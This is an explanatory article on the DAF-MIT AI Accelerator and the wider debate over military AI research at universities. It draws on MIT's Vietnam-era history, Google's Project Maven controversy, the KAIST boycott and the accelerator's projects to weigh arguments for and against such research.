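# The debate over the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator and military AI research at universities

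## The 2019 agreement and MIT's promise of no weapons research

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the US Department of the Air Force (DAF) have jointly run the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, an artificial intelligence research programme, since 2019. The DAF includes both the Air Force and the Space Force. The Air Force pays for the programme, and MIT faculty, research staff and students do the work alongside serving officers and enlisted personnel. According to the Accelerator, it began with ten projects and has since grown to more than 20, and in 2024 the two sides renewed their agreement for another five years.

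The programme is open to dispute because an air force exists to fight wars. On the day it was announced in 2019, Maria Zuber, then MIT's vice president for research, told a reporter that MIT does not do weapons research. People at MIT had been arguing since the Vietnam War about where research for the military ends and weapons work begins, and a year earlier Google's employees had pressed the same argument at their own company. Few critics have targeted the accelerator by name, and the largest recent student campaign against military money at MIT concerned grants from Israel's Ministry of Defense instead. Still, what MIT promised in 2019 is less clear than Zuber's wording suggests.

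### Lincoln, Draper and the rules on secret research

MIT's large-scale military work dates from the Second World War, when its Radiation Laboratory, with a staff of nearly 4,000, secretly developed more than a hundred radar systems and devices. *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), a faculty committee's report on secrecy in research, recounts that the Air Force asked MIT for help with air defence in 1950. This request led to Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre that MIT still runs for the Pentagon, off campus in Lexington, Massachusetts. James Killian, then MIT's president, did not want classified research on the Cambridge campus. One of Lincoln's first big products was SAGE, a nationwide network that connected radars and anti-aircraft weapons to digital computers.

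MIT also had the Instrumentation Laboratory, where the engineer Charles Stark Draper and his staff designed guidance systems for ballistic missiles and later for the Apollo moon flights. By 1969 the controversy over military research at MIT centered on this laboratory and Lincoln. *Universities*, a Time article from that autumn, put MIT's Pentagon funding for the previous year at $108 million, more than any other American university received. Only $17 million went to the campus, mostly for unclassified research. Lincoln had developed a radar that could detect Viet Cong fighters through jungle foliage, and the Instrumentation Laboratory had designed the guidance for the multiple warheads of the Navy's Poseidon missile.

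On 4 March 1969 a group of faculty and students stopped their research for a day of public protest. President Howard Johnson set up a panel under William Pounds, dean of the management school. The panel advised the laboratories to take on more civilian work, reduce secrecy and refuse to develop prototype weapons except in a grave national emergency. The faculty backed the advice by 450 votes to 11. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported in October that both laboratories could still do much of their defence work under these recommendations.

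The executive committee of the MIT Corporation, the university's governing board, was stricter and barred new work on "systems intended for operational deployment as military weapons". Draper thought defence research had a vital role and opposed the change; The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969) covered his departure. In November, 375 protesters blocked an entrance to one of the Instrumentation Laboratory's buildings for three hours, until several hundred police dispersed them. The following May, Johnson announced that, under the board's directive, MIT could not keep the laboratory. The laboratory took Draper's name and in 1973 became an independent corporation.

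MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory. Its research vice president, Albert Hill, explained in The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs* that Lincoln's work was "not so close to the hardware". MIT thus drew its line very near the weapon itself. Missile guidance crossed that line, but radar for finding people in a jungle did not, or at least not far enough for MIT to feel obliged to part with the laboratory that had developed it.

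The rules MIT later wrote for its campus concern secrecy. Since 1975, any campus project that needs classification has required the provost's approval, and Chan and colleagues found that no provost had given it in the 27 years before their report. They recommended that MIT keep classified research off campus and never require a student to hold a security clearance for a thesis. They defined "campus" loosely as the places where students take part in education and research, and excluded Lincoln Laboratory because it does classified work in facilities with controlled access. Most research on campus is fundamental research, which a 1985 presidential directive defined as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share.

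The rule requires open results, whatever the research is for, so a project on recognising vehicles from the air would satisfy it if its results were open. MIT's *14.1 Research Policy and Research Support*, last updated in May 2024, has no test of purpose either. Its four criteria for judging a proposed project concern supervision, the load on academic staff, space, and the total volume of research. Under the same policy, MIT has an "inherent obligation" to serve the public, especially any branch of government. The table of contents in MIT's *14.0 Research Policies and Public and Private Support* has an entry for relations with intelligence agencies but none for weapons. The present criteria have no counterpart to the 1969 directive, which Chan and colleagues recount in their history chapter.

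### Project Maven and Google's pledge

The Pentagon's analysts could not keep up with the video from its roughly 1,100 drones, so in 2017 it began Project Maven to use commercial AI to pick out objects in the footage. The Intercept (2018) described the purpose more bluntly, as better targeting of bombing strikes against the Islamic State. Google won a contract in September 2017, working through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended the work in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* (Greene, 2018) as "low-res object identification" with the overarching aim of saving lives.

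News of the Maven contract broke in March 2018. By 4 April, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, later put the number at about 4,000. The employees opened the letter by stating that Google "should not be in the business of war". They wanted Pichai to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, Fortune (2018) reported. About a dozen people resigned. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter, so academics were already involved in the dispute before MIT made its agreement.

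On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the 18-month contract when it expired in March 2019. Google had played down the deal, saying it was worth $9 million, but The Intercept reported that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

A week later Google published AI principles listing things it would not build, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance technology that violated international norms. The employees had asked for much more. In the same document, Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It also planned to complete the remaining nine months of Maven, and Greene wrote that it would do so in a way consistent with the new principles. If so, Google did not think the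 pledge necessarily ruled out labelling objects in drone video for the Pentagon.

The pledge lasted less than seven years. On 4 February 2025, Google removed its commitments on weapons and surveillance (Fortune, 2025). Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the new text refers to "appropriate human oversight" and accepted principles of international law but does not list forbidden uses.

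In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and that the number later reached about a thousand. Management told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. Under the contract, Google's technology should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without proper human control, but experts say the company could not enforce these limits. A former employee who had quit over Maven told Nolan that protest now has less effect because layoffs have weakened employees' bargaining position and Google has shut down many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise in 2018.

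Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who spent two months trying to stop the deal, has since left. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner reports that Hassabis insisted the company's principles "haven't changed". Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that another employee, research engineer Sofia Liguori, resigned in October over the company's military contracts.

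In May 2019, Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons was eleven months old, and its Maven contract had just expired. Anyone at MIT signing an AI agreement with the Air Force knew what had happened to the military's last prominent AI partner.

### The agreement of May 2019

Air Force Secretary Heather Wilson announced the agreement on 20 May 2019. MIT News' *MIT and U.S. Air Force sign agreement to launch AI Accelerator* lists most of the terms. The Air Force planned to spend about $15 million a year, equal to about 0.6 per cent of its $2.5 billion annual budget for basic and early-stage research. MIT expected the money to support at least ten research projects.

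Eleven Air Force members were to join MIT professors and students on the project teams. MIT also promised to include people who work on technology policy, history and ethics. The programme would be based at Beaver Works, an MIT innovation centre in Kendall Square, Cambridge, and be part of the new Schwarzman College of Computing. Daniela Rus, director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), spoke for the research side.

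Lincoln Laboratory was involved from the start. MIT announced that Lincoln would open its specialised facilities and resources to the programme "to support Air Force mission requirements". Lincoln also supplied people for the first ten projects, which the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator describes as joint work by researchers from the campus, Lincoln and the Air Force.

The two partners described the research a little differently. MIT's examples were disaster relief, medical readiness, data management, maintenance and logistics, vehicle safety and resistance to cyberattack, and it stressed problems that mattered to society as well as to the Air Force. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force announces artificial intelligence research with MIT* repeats several of these examples and adds "situational awareness" and "decision support". These broad military terms can mean knowing where a flood has cut the roads,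 or knowing where the enemy is and choosing what to do about it. The Air Force also wrote that its team would field practical AI for "real-world, national security challenges". MIT also mentioned tools for planning, control and complex decisions, and gave aircraft maintenance as the example.

Both sides called the work fundamental research, and neither set any limit on weapons in its announcement. Neither announcement included the text of the cooperative agreement (FA8750-19-2-1000), so it is unclear from them whether the agreement has a clause about weapons.

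### What MIT ruled out, and who said so

The evidence for the limits comes almost entirely from one news article, *The US Air Force is enlisting MIT to help sharpen its AI*, which Will Knight wrote for the MIT-owned magazine MIT Technology Review on the day of the announcement. Some of the limits carry much more authority than others.

Knight quoted the phrase "for the public good" without naming a speaker. He explained in his own words that it meant applications relevant to the Air Force's humanitarian work "and not directly connected to the development of weapons". Somebody at MIT or in the Air Force presumably told him something like this, but he did not attribute it to a named official. When MIT News later added an extract from the article to its own announcement, it kept the part about the public good and humanitarian work and stopped just before the part about weapons.

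"MIT does not do weapons research" is a direct quotation from Zuber, and it carries the most weight of all the statements. She was the university's senior research officer, and Knight presents the remark as her answer to people worried that the collaboration might lead to weapons. It is an odd promise, because Zuber was describing MIT in general, in the present tense, and left listeners to infer that the accelerator would be no exception. VentureBeat soon reported that she had ruled out "autonomous weaponry", a much smaller category that would leave MIT free to work on any weapon fired by a human, but nothing in Knight's quotation supports that narrower version.

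Zuber's other assurance was that "no one will be forced to collaborate". This one has some backing in MIT's official announcement, where she spoke of researchers "who choose to participate". It lets individual professors and students decline on grounds of conscience, but it doesn't limit what those who take part may build.

None of the four is a written rule. When Google dropped its pledge, outsiders could compare the old and new texts and see when the change was made. For MIT, they have only a few remarks in a magazine, which can be read in at least three ways.

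On the loosest reading, MIT's promise means only that nobody at MIT builds a weapon. Zuber's sentence easily fits this reading. It would permit much military AI, including software for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the gathering and interpretation of information about places and opponents. It would also have permitted Google's work on Maven, since Google wrote programs that labelled objects in video and did not build weapons.

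Knight's paraphrase sets a stricter condition, that the research must not feed directly into the development of weapons. Whether a project meets it depends on what counts as "directly". If an MIT team published a vision algorithm and a defence contractor later adapted it for a missile, MIT could fairly call the connection indirect, unless the team had tuned the algorithm on the contractor's own data. The condition also covers only the *development* of weapons, so it leaves out software that helps an existing drone find its target, the kind of use that mattered most in 2018. Google's managers and its protesting employees would probably have disagreed about whether Maven failed this test.

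The strictest reading of MIT's promise, based on Knight's explanation of "the public good", is that the accelerator serves only humanitarian ends. That was hard to believe even on the first day. Disaster relief was a real part of the plan, but the Air Force's statement was about national security, and better maintenance keeps bombers flying as well as relief flights. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator now describes its mission as a "competitive advantage in the defense and civilian sectors".

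That leaves the first two. Most readers of the article would have understood something like the second, and it is the more useful standard for judging the projects that followed. But only the first is supported by words that an MIT official is on record as saying, and it also matches how MIT settled the question in 1970.

Whether Zuber's promise holds for Lincoln Laboratory depends on what "weapons research" means. Taken literally, "MIT" includes Lincoln, which MIT runs and whose staff have their own category of MIT research appointment. If weapons research means building weapons, the promise might barely cover Lincoln, by the same reasoning Hill used when he said that Lincoln was not so close to the hardware. If it means research that feeds directly into weapons, the promise cannot fit Lincoln's history, because SAGE was built to connect radars to anti-aircraft weapons. The promise can therefore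 mean more than "we build no weapons" only if it is limited to the campus.

There is precedent for excluding Lincoln, since Chan and colleagues had already defined the campus without it. But Lincoln provides researchers and facilities for the accelerator's projects, so a promise that covered only the campus would leave out part of the programme. In the remarks Knight quoted, Zuber did not specify whether she meant the campus alone or Lincoln as well.

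## Arguments for and against military AI research at universities

When Will Knight reported the launch for MIT Technology Review, he thought the assurance about weapons might spare MIT a backlash from students, though he called that "far from certain". Hardly any backlash appeared in print. From 2019 to 2023, critics at MIT wrote about donors, the new college of computing and the ethics of AI, but did not mention the accelerator. The only known sustained criticism that named the accelerator in those years came from outside MIT, in January 2023.

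### Critics at MIT in 2019

Rodrigo Ochigame worked on AI ethics as a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab for 14 months, stopping in August 2019 when the lab's director, Joichi Ito, admitted taking money from the financier Jeffrey Epstein. In The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Ochigame described watching MIT help the US military "brush aside the moral complexities of drone warfare". MIT had hosted a talk on AI and ethics by Henry Kissinger and given input on the AI ethics principles that a Pentagon advisory board published in November 2019. The board avoided the word "fairness" because the Pentagon wants its fights to be unfair, and accepted that some systems would be justifiably biased towards targeting enemy combatants. Neither example involves the accelerator, which was seven months old when the essay appeared.

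Ochigame argues more broadly that companies and the military promote voluntary principles and technical adjustments to avoid legal bans, which lets officials discuss how to target well without discussing whether to prohibit drones for targeted killing. The argument bears on MIT's 2019 assurances, which were also voluntary, and Ochigame would presumably have doubted the university's promise to put ethics specialists on the programme. But the essay's evidence is much stronger on industry, where Ochigame quotes internal emails about lobbying over pretrial detention, than on the military.

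Two months earlier, Ochigame and eight others, among them the philosopher Sally Haslanger and the physicist Edmund Bertschinger, published a column in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2019). They complained that an official working group on the social implications of computing had "sidestepped" questions about the Schwarzman College's corporate and military ties. The accelerator belongs to that college, so the complaint probably covers it, but the column was mostly about Epstein, the oil billionaire David Koch and Saudi Arabia.

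Their remedy was an elected body of faculty, students, staff and alumni with binding power over controversial gifts and research contracts, including existing ones, so it could have ruled on the Air Force agreement. On 16 October nine professors proposed a weaker body, an elected committee to draft standards for outside funding, and the faculty meeting voted it down by a wide margin.

### Klare's objection to airmen on campus

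Michael Klare is professor emeritus of peace and world-security studies at Hampshire College and defence correspondent of The Nation, a left-wing magazine. In *The Pentagon's Quest for Academic Intelligence*, Klare (2023) contrasts the accelerator with the restricted off-campus centres where many universities put their classified military research after the Vietnam War, away from "ordinary (and sometimes rowdy) campus life". Lincoln Laboratory is such a centre, and Klare describes its work as advanced weapons research. He calls the accelerator "very different" because it brings officers and enlisted airmen to Cambridge to work with faculty and students. MIT describes the officers and airmen as "embedded", and Klare asks since when American universities have needed embedded soldiers.

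Klare argues that the military can't get AI from Boeing and Lockheed Martin the way it gets planes and missiles, because algorithms come from computer scientists at universities and the start-ups around them. Mark Esper, then secretary of the Army, told Congress in 2018 that the service needed "proximity to academia". If Klare is right, the Air Force wants access to the computer scientists themselves, which a grant and published papers would not give it.

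Klare doesn't show that the airmen's presence has done any harm. He has no example of a student under pressure or of a project that officers bent towards weapons, and one could argue that unclassified work in Cambridge is easier to watch than secret work in Lexington. His point has more force as one about separation. Under the older arrangement a student could take a degree at MIT and have nothing to do with the military, and colleagues in uniform make that harder. (He also understates the money: the $15 million he gives as the founding sum was the planned budget for each year.)

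Klare first compares MIT with Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where the Army set up an AI Task Force. Its soldiers study computer science and develop algorithms with faculty and students. The first class had 20 officers and five civilians, who were to begin a two-year master's programme in August 2020, according to Army Futures Command's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Welcomes Inaugural Class of AI Scholars* (2020). The parallel with MIT is a little loose, since the task force's operational staff worked at a robotics centre about two miles from the main campus, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Task Force taking giant leaps forward*, though that centre is an integral part of the university's Robotics Institute.

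The University of Texas at Austin has closer ties to the military. The Army placed its Futures Command, which oversees the development of future weapons, in a university-owned office building, and the command's staff also work in several campus laboratories. The command and the university created a robotics centre where professors and students work on robots that detect changes in terrain and on defences for computer networks. Klare writes that as their inventions come to resemble combat devices, they will be able to test them at Texas A&M University, which is building a 2,000-acre proving ground for autonomous weapons. He does not describe a comparable path from campus laboratory to weapons test for MIT.

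Klare wants each campus to find out how much research and training the Pentagon pays for, how much of it is classified, and whether administrators are open about the ties. He also wants universities to debate whether their laboratories should develop weapons at all, but he does not ask them to end these programmes. MIT can answer the question about classification fairly easily for its campus, where it has long refused such projects. It has only Zuber's ambiguous assurance about weapons.

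Klare wrote that he could not detect serious discussion of these matters among faculty, staff and students in any of these cases. That is too strong for Carnegie Mellon. In the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Some students, faculty remain uneasy about CMU's Army AI Task Force* (2019), Wilson Ekern, a second-year student, objected that the university had not asked for "any campus input". Ekern belonged to Students for a Democratic Society, which attacked the task force in the student newspaper. About ten of its members had earlier handed out fliers at an event where weapons companies were recruiting. Robert Strauss, a professor of economics and public policy, also objected. Still, this opposition was much smaller than the protests at MIT in 1969, and Klare seems to have been right about the accelerator.

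### What a university is for

Vietnam-era critics held that war research betrayed the university's commitment to what Klare calls the "open, life-affirming pursuit of knowledge". Klare also worries that weapons design wastes the work of scientists who could be studying climate change or pandemics. *How is Hopkins involved in nuclear arms research?* (Wadsten, 2019) quotes a similar argument from Alicia Sanders-Zakre of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons about Johns Hopkins University, whose Applied Physics Laboratory does nuclear weapons work. She argues that universities promise in their mission statements to make the world better, and that nuclear weapons don't do this.

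Francis Gavin, who directs a centre for global affairs at Hopkins, responded by asking whether students would have preferred that Hopkins and MIT "sit out World War II" or the Cold War. Zuber made a milder version of this appeal in 2019, when she called the Air Force agreement an expression of MIT's "core value of service to the nation". When the Army announced a $72 million research agreement at Carnegie Mellon, the university's president, Farnam Jahanian, was eager to "better serve the army mission" (Linder, 2019).

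Gavin's question is a good reply to anyone who thinks a university should never do military work, since few people would have wanted MIT to leave radar to somebody else in 1940. It is less useful for judging a particular programme in peacetime, and the Pounds panel had already addressed his point in 1969 by making an exception for a grave national emergency. To defend the accelerator on Gavin's grounds, one has to argue either that competition with China and Russia is such an emergency or that the work is far enough from weapons not to need the exception. MIT has mostly made the second argument. Air Force Secretary Heather Wilson leaned towards the first, naming Russia's and China's adoption of military AI as a key driver of the effort.

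### Open results

Universities often point to publication as a safeguard. Michael McQuade, Carnegie Mellon's vice president for research, expected the task force's first projects to be unclassified, with findings "available for study and use" by scientists and the public. He said the work would begin with predictive maintenance and logistics.

Sanders-Zakre makes the serious complaint that secrecy at the Applied Physics Laboratory prevents outsiders from finding out how much nuclear weapons work goes on there. This complaint applies less to the accelerator, which had produced nearly 500 papers by its renewal in 2024, according to the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *Accelerating Into the Future*.

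Publishing research does not prevent its military use, because armies can read journals too. Sanders-Zakre points out that some basic research has many uses, and that the government pays for it because one of them is nuclear weapons. Publishing the results doesn't change that. A paper from the accelerator by Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues (2025) includes a notice that lets the US government reprint the work for its own purposes regardless of copyright. Since even the Chinese air force can read the paper, this routine notice hardly matters.

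Unlike its rivals, the US Air Force gains the experience of the people who worked on the projects, which was Klare's original concern. In *The Pentagon Should Carve Out MIT*, published in The Daily Caller, Jesse Hamel, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel who studied at MIT from 2023 to 2025, gives an example of how such knowledge spreads. He founded a company that builds autonomous systems for battlefields without GPS and recruited its technical core from CSAIL. Hamel presents this as a reason for the Pentagon to keep sending officers to MIT, but Klare could equally cite it to support his own case. Neither classification rules nor open publication would affect knowledge passed on through hiring.

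### Dual use

The accelerator defends its projects as dual use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then its Air Force director, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2021 that every project the partners chose "had to have a use for a military application as well as" one for society. Gavin thinks civilian and military uses are inseparable. Radar, sonar and the internet all came out of military work, and he doesn't see how anyone could accept those and reject the rest.

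Duncan Parke, a Hopkins student, had done computer vision research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He told Wadsten that the techniques that guide drones can also update online maps or track algae in the sea. Parke concluded that scientists should be held responsible only for uses they knowingly contribute to. Another student, Julia An, feared that any stricter standard would make very many people responsible for every weapon.

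Hamilton's rule is a weak limit on weapons work, though. It excludes research with no civilian use and research with no military use, but allows nearly everything else. Software that finds vehicles in aerial images for a targeting team would pass because it could also count stranded cars after a flood. A project can therefore meet Hamilton's rule and still break the promise that most readers took from Knight's article.

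Parke's standard is also harder on the accelerator than it first appears. A mathematician whose theorem is used in a missile 20 years later can truthfully say that nobody could have known. An MIT researcher whose project needed a military application to win approval, and who has an airman on the team, can say this only about the details of how the work will be used, not about the general kind of use. How much that matters depends on the application, such as whether the Air Force will use the software to schedule training flights or to pick out trucks.

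Colonel Randy Gordon, an earlier director, told MilitarySpot that decades of science fiction had taught people to expect "killer robots" from military AI, and that this was far-fetched. That may be true, but people also object to military AI that doesn't require robots, as Google's employees did with the software in Project Maven.

### Who decides, and who pays

Zuber and McQuade both stressed that taking part was voluntary. For a researcher who wants to work with the Air Force, this is a matter of academic freedom, and a ban would let the majority's moral judgment override the individual's. But a professor who stays out of a programme still works at a university that has lent it a name and a building, and a doctoral student may find it awkward to decline if the adviser's money comes from the Air Force. Critics at Carnegie Mellon objected to the lack of consultation, which Strauss saw as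 an "accelerating decline in the faculty governance" of the university. When reporters asked whether Carnegie Mellon had an ethics committee to assess the partnership, Jahanian did not answer directly and said that the task force would create a forum for discussing ethics.

MIT's president, L. Rafael Reif, rejected the elected body that Ochigame's group proposed. He argued that an election could not guarantee a balance of viewpoints, backgrounds and expertise, whereas administrators could seek one when making appointments. The group replied in The Tech in November 2019 that more than 100 faculty members had signed a letter of protest over Epstein, and that the administration had since picked none of them for its new committees.

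MIT sometimes decides for all its researchers which sponsors are acceptable. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Reif ended the university's relationship with the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology near Moscow, although MIT researchers were leading projects there. According to a 2024 guest column in The Tech, MIT gave them transitional funding and the research continued without the Russian ties. This precedent means that "researchers choose their own sponsors", an argument MIT used again in 2024 and 2025, can't be a complete defence, though it doesn't imply that MIT should treat the US Air Force like a Russian institute. MIT's leaders must also consider a sponsor acceptable, and they owe critics a reason for that judgment.

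The freedom to choose also depends on what other funding is available. More than half of the Pentagon's basic research budget goes to universities, and the Pentagon is a major source of funds in some fields, according to a Congressional Research Service report quoted by the Post-Gazette. Omeish, a Harvard student columnist, put defence and security at over 48 per cent of the whole US research and development budget in 2019. Ochigame's group warned that sponsors influence what researchers study. The group also quoted Zuber's 2017 remark that "MIT subsidizes every research grant that it receives", because most sponsors don't pay the full overheads, and concluded that tuition fees were helping to pay for oil companies' research. Tuition fees would also be helping to pay for the Air Force's research if its agreement leaves part of the overheads to MIT, but those terms are not public.

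Reif answered that falling federal investment had forced MIT to look for other support. But if MIT turned down Pentagon money, it would probably need more from corporations and rich donors, the sponsors Ochigame's group trusted least.

### The boycott of KAIST

In one case, academics did get a university to accept a limit on military AI research. On 20 February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a centre for defence and AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Korean newspapers reported that the centre would work on AI for weapons. The reported weapons included unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*.

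Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, organised a protest letter, the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (Walsh, Williams and colleagues, 2018). More than 50 researchers in 30 countries signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They pledged to boycott the whole university, refusing to visit KAIST, host its staff or contribute to its research until Shin gave an assurance that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". Four of the signatories worked in the United States, none of them at MIT.

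KAIST replied within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Shin said KAIST had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons or killer robots, and promised that it would do no research "counter to human dignity including autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". Walsh told reporters he still had "a few question marks", according to Fortune (2018), but the following Monday he announced the end of the boycott.

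The signatories' demands were modest, and KAIST met them in full. The centre stayed open, Hanwha stayed in it, and KAIST remained free to work on any weapon that a human controls. Taken literally, Zuber's statement a year later excludes far more, but Shin's commitment is more definite because he made it about a named centre, in reply to a written demand, and colleagues abroad could resume the boycott if he broke it. When the Army came to Carnegie Mellon in 2019, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch wanted much the same limit there. Task & Purpose quoted her warning that, without explicit guidelines, things were "going to get out of hand". No comparable boycott of Carnegie Mellon or MIT is known.

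### If others do the work anyway

Army officials at the Carnegie Mellon launch argued that America's adversaries were already developing military AI, so the Army needed to work with universities to keep American casualties down. *CMU, U.S. Army Partner To Create AI For Future Wars* (Boden, 2019) also quotes Esper's hope that AI would "lift the fog of war". On this view, a university that refuses such work does not make the world any less dangerous and leaves its own country's soldiers slightly worse off.

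Google employees who opposed Maven faced the argument that others would do the work if Google refused, since Microsoft and Amazon were also working for the Pentagon. They answered that this made the contract no less risky for Google. This gave Google a reason not to take part, but the employees were conceding that the drones may fly anyway. The KAIST case suggests that refusal can do more when it is collective, because Shin needed the goodwill of researchers abroad. The US Air Force doesn't depend on any single university in that way. But if MIT's experts were as easy to replace as the argument implies, the Air Force would have had little reason to send its people to Cambridge.

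A supplier might instead accept the work but set conditions. Anthropic, an AI company, sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, although a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

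OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's principles prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. A critic in *The fog of war is no cover for unethical AI* called this "blithe assurance".

A university that publishes its results has even less control over their use than Anthropic, which could propose terms and withhold its software. Once an MIT team publishes a method, any air force can use it. If MIT wants to keep the accelerator away from weapons, it has to do so when it chooses the projects.

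## What the accelerator has worked on since 2020

### How a project is chosen and run

For most university research, the Air Force advertises topics and researchers apply for grants. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airmen and Guardians are Accelerating AI From the Campus of MIT* (2021), the Air Force and MIT chose the accelerator's first ten projects together, and Colonel Tucker Hamilton required each to have both a military and a societal use. *Developing a Series of AI Challenges* (Gadepally, Angelides and colleagues, 2022) adds that the accelerator looks for problems that investor-backed technology companies are unlikely to fund. This probably favours work for which the government is the main customer.

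Every project also goes through a security review, and those that collect data from people need approval from ethics boards. Gadepally and colleagues write that "most projects do not have negative societal impact", but they don't say which projects are the exceptions. The checks they describe don't include a review of how the Air Force might later use the results.

A typical team has an MIT professor in charge, a lead from Lincoln Laboratory and an Air Force liaison. Of the 15 projects on the accelerator's 2026 list, 14 have a named Lincoln lead, so a promise limited to the campus would not cover a senior member of nearly every team.

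Besides carrying messages to the Pentagon, the liaisons take part in the research. In 2021 the accelerator had 12 active-duty troops and four reservists, three of whom ran AI companies in civilian life. Hamilton said they helped to write code and told researchers how a pilot would use a tool in the field. Captain Amelia Leonard, in *DAF-MIT AIA Hosts T3 Event*, describes them as contributors who "shape research direction and keep it tethered to mission needs". Steering the research is evidently part of their job, though this doesn't show that they have pushed a project towards weapons.

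### The first ten projects

The accelerator began work in January 2020 on ten projects, divided into 15 lines of research. One was a scheduling assistant. Air Force squadrons plan their flights by hand, which is slow, and one change can upset the whole plan. Hamsa Balakrishnan's team wrote software to build a schedule and quickly rebuild it when circumstances change. By 2024 the Air Force had put a prototype, the Puckboard Intelligent Recommendation Engine, into four operational flying squadrons.

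Another team, under the mathematician Alan Edelman, worked on navigation without GPS. The Earth's magnetic field varies slightly from place to place, so an aircraft can estimate its position by measuring the field and comparing the result with a map. This method would be very difficult to jam, but the aircraft's own magnetic field contaminates the measurement.

The team published about 40 hours of data from a survey aircraft flying around Ottawa. The aircraft had one sensor on a boom behind the tail, where it interfered little with the readings, and others in the cabin, where it interfered more. Researchers could train a program on both sets of readings to remove the interference. According to the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, the team used this method to navigate in real time aboard a C-17A transport plane in May 2023. An airliner or a bomber that had lost GPS could use the method.

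The project most relevant to the earlier argument about Project Maven concerned synthetic aperture radar, which makes detailed images of the ground at night and through cloud. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *Multimodal Vision for Synthetic Aperture Radar* presents this as an advantage in disaster relief. The same paragraph lists better "Automatic Target Recognition" among the project's aims. Such software finds and labels objects of military interest in sensor data, much as Google's programs did for Maven.

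In the team's public competition, by contrast, entrants used about 12 million satellite images to track deforestation in the Amazon. One task was to predict from a radar image what an ordinary camera would have captured, a skill that would be equally useful to a conservation agency, a rescue team or a military analyst. No public source shows that the Air Force used the project's results to choose targets. But target recognition was among the project's published aims, so the programme was never limited to humanitarian work, even in its first phase.

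The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator involved more than 150 faculty, researchers and students by 7 May 2024, when General David Allvin, the Air Force's chief of staff, joined Daniela Rus at MIT to mark the programme's five-year renewal. Other scientists and engineers had cited its papers over 8,000 times. The practical results it listed included the scheduling prototype and language software for the chat systems of the 618th Air Operations Center in Illinois. The software searches messages and picks out trends to help with command and control. Researchers had also flown an aircraft autonomously with a "liquid" neural network, a new class of machine-learning algorithm.

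None of these transfers is a weapon, but the descriptions come from the Air Force's own publicity, which includes no figures on how well the tools worked and might omit more sensitive uses.

### The projects in 2026

Much of the accelerator's current research could belong to any large computer science department. Teams are working on faster programming tools, language models that don't invent facts, and AI agents that resolve conflicts by negotiating. Other projects have a more obvious military use.

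Dava Newman's Earth Intelligence Engine forecasts weather on Earth and in space. The accelerator has also published TorNet, a set of more than 200,000 weather-radar samples, each marked to show whether there was a tornado. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025) reports that a neural network trained on TorNet detected tornadoes more accurately than the established algorithms. Better detection benefits anyone living in the path of a tornado, but the paper also points out that the south-eastern United States, where the threat has grown, has several military sites.

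The project's description has narrowed. The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator lists climate projections and foresight into "environmentally driven humanitarian crises" among the project's first-phase aims. The 2026 description omits both but keeps the protection of people and property and "enhanced mission support".

Sertac Karaman's robot project replaced "Rapid Disaster Response" in its title with "Personnel Recovery", usually a military term for getting one's own people out of danger. The technical problem has probably changed less than the title. The project originally planned to use drones to survey disaster areas and find survivors. The team still wants robots to find survivors in disaster zones, but the project now also includes ground vehicles, dense foliage and "potentially contested" environments, where an enemy may be trying to stop the rescue.

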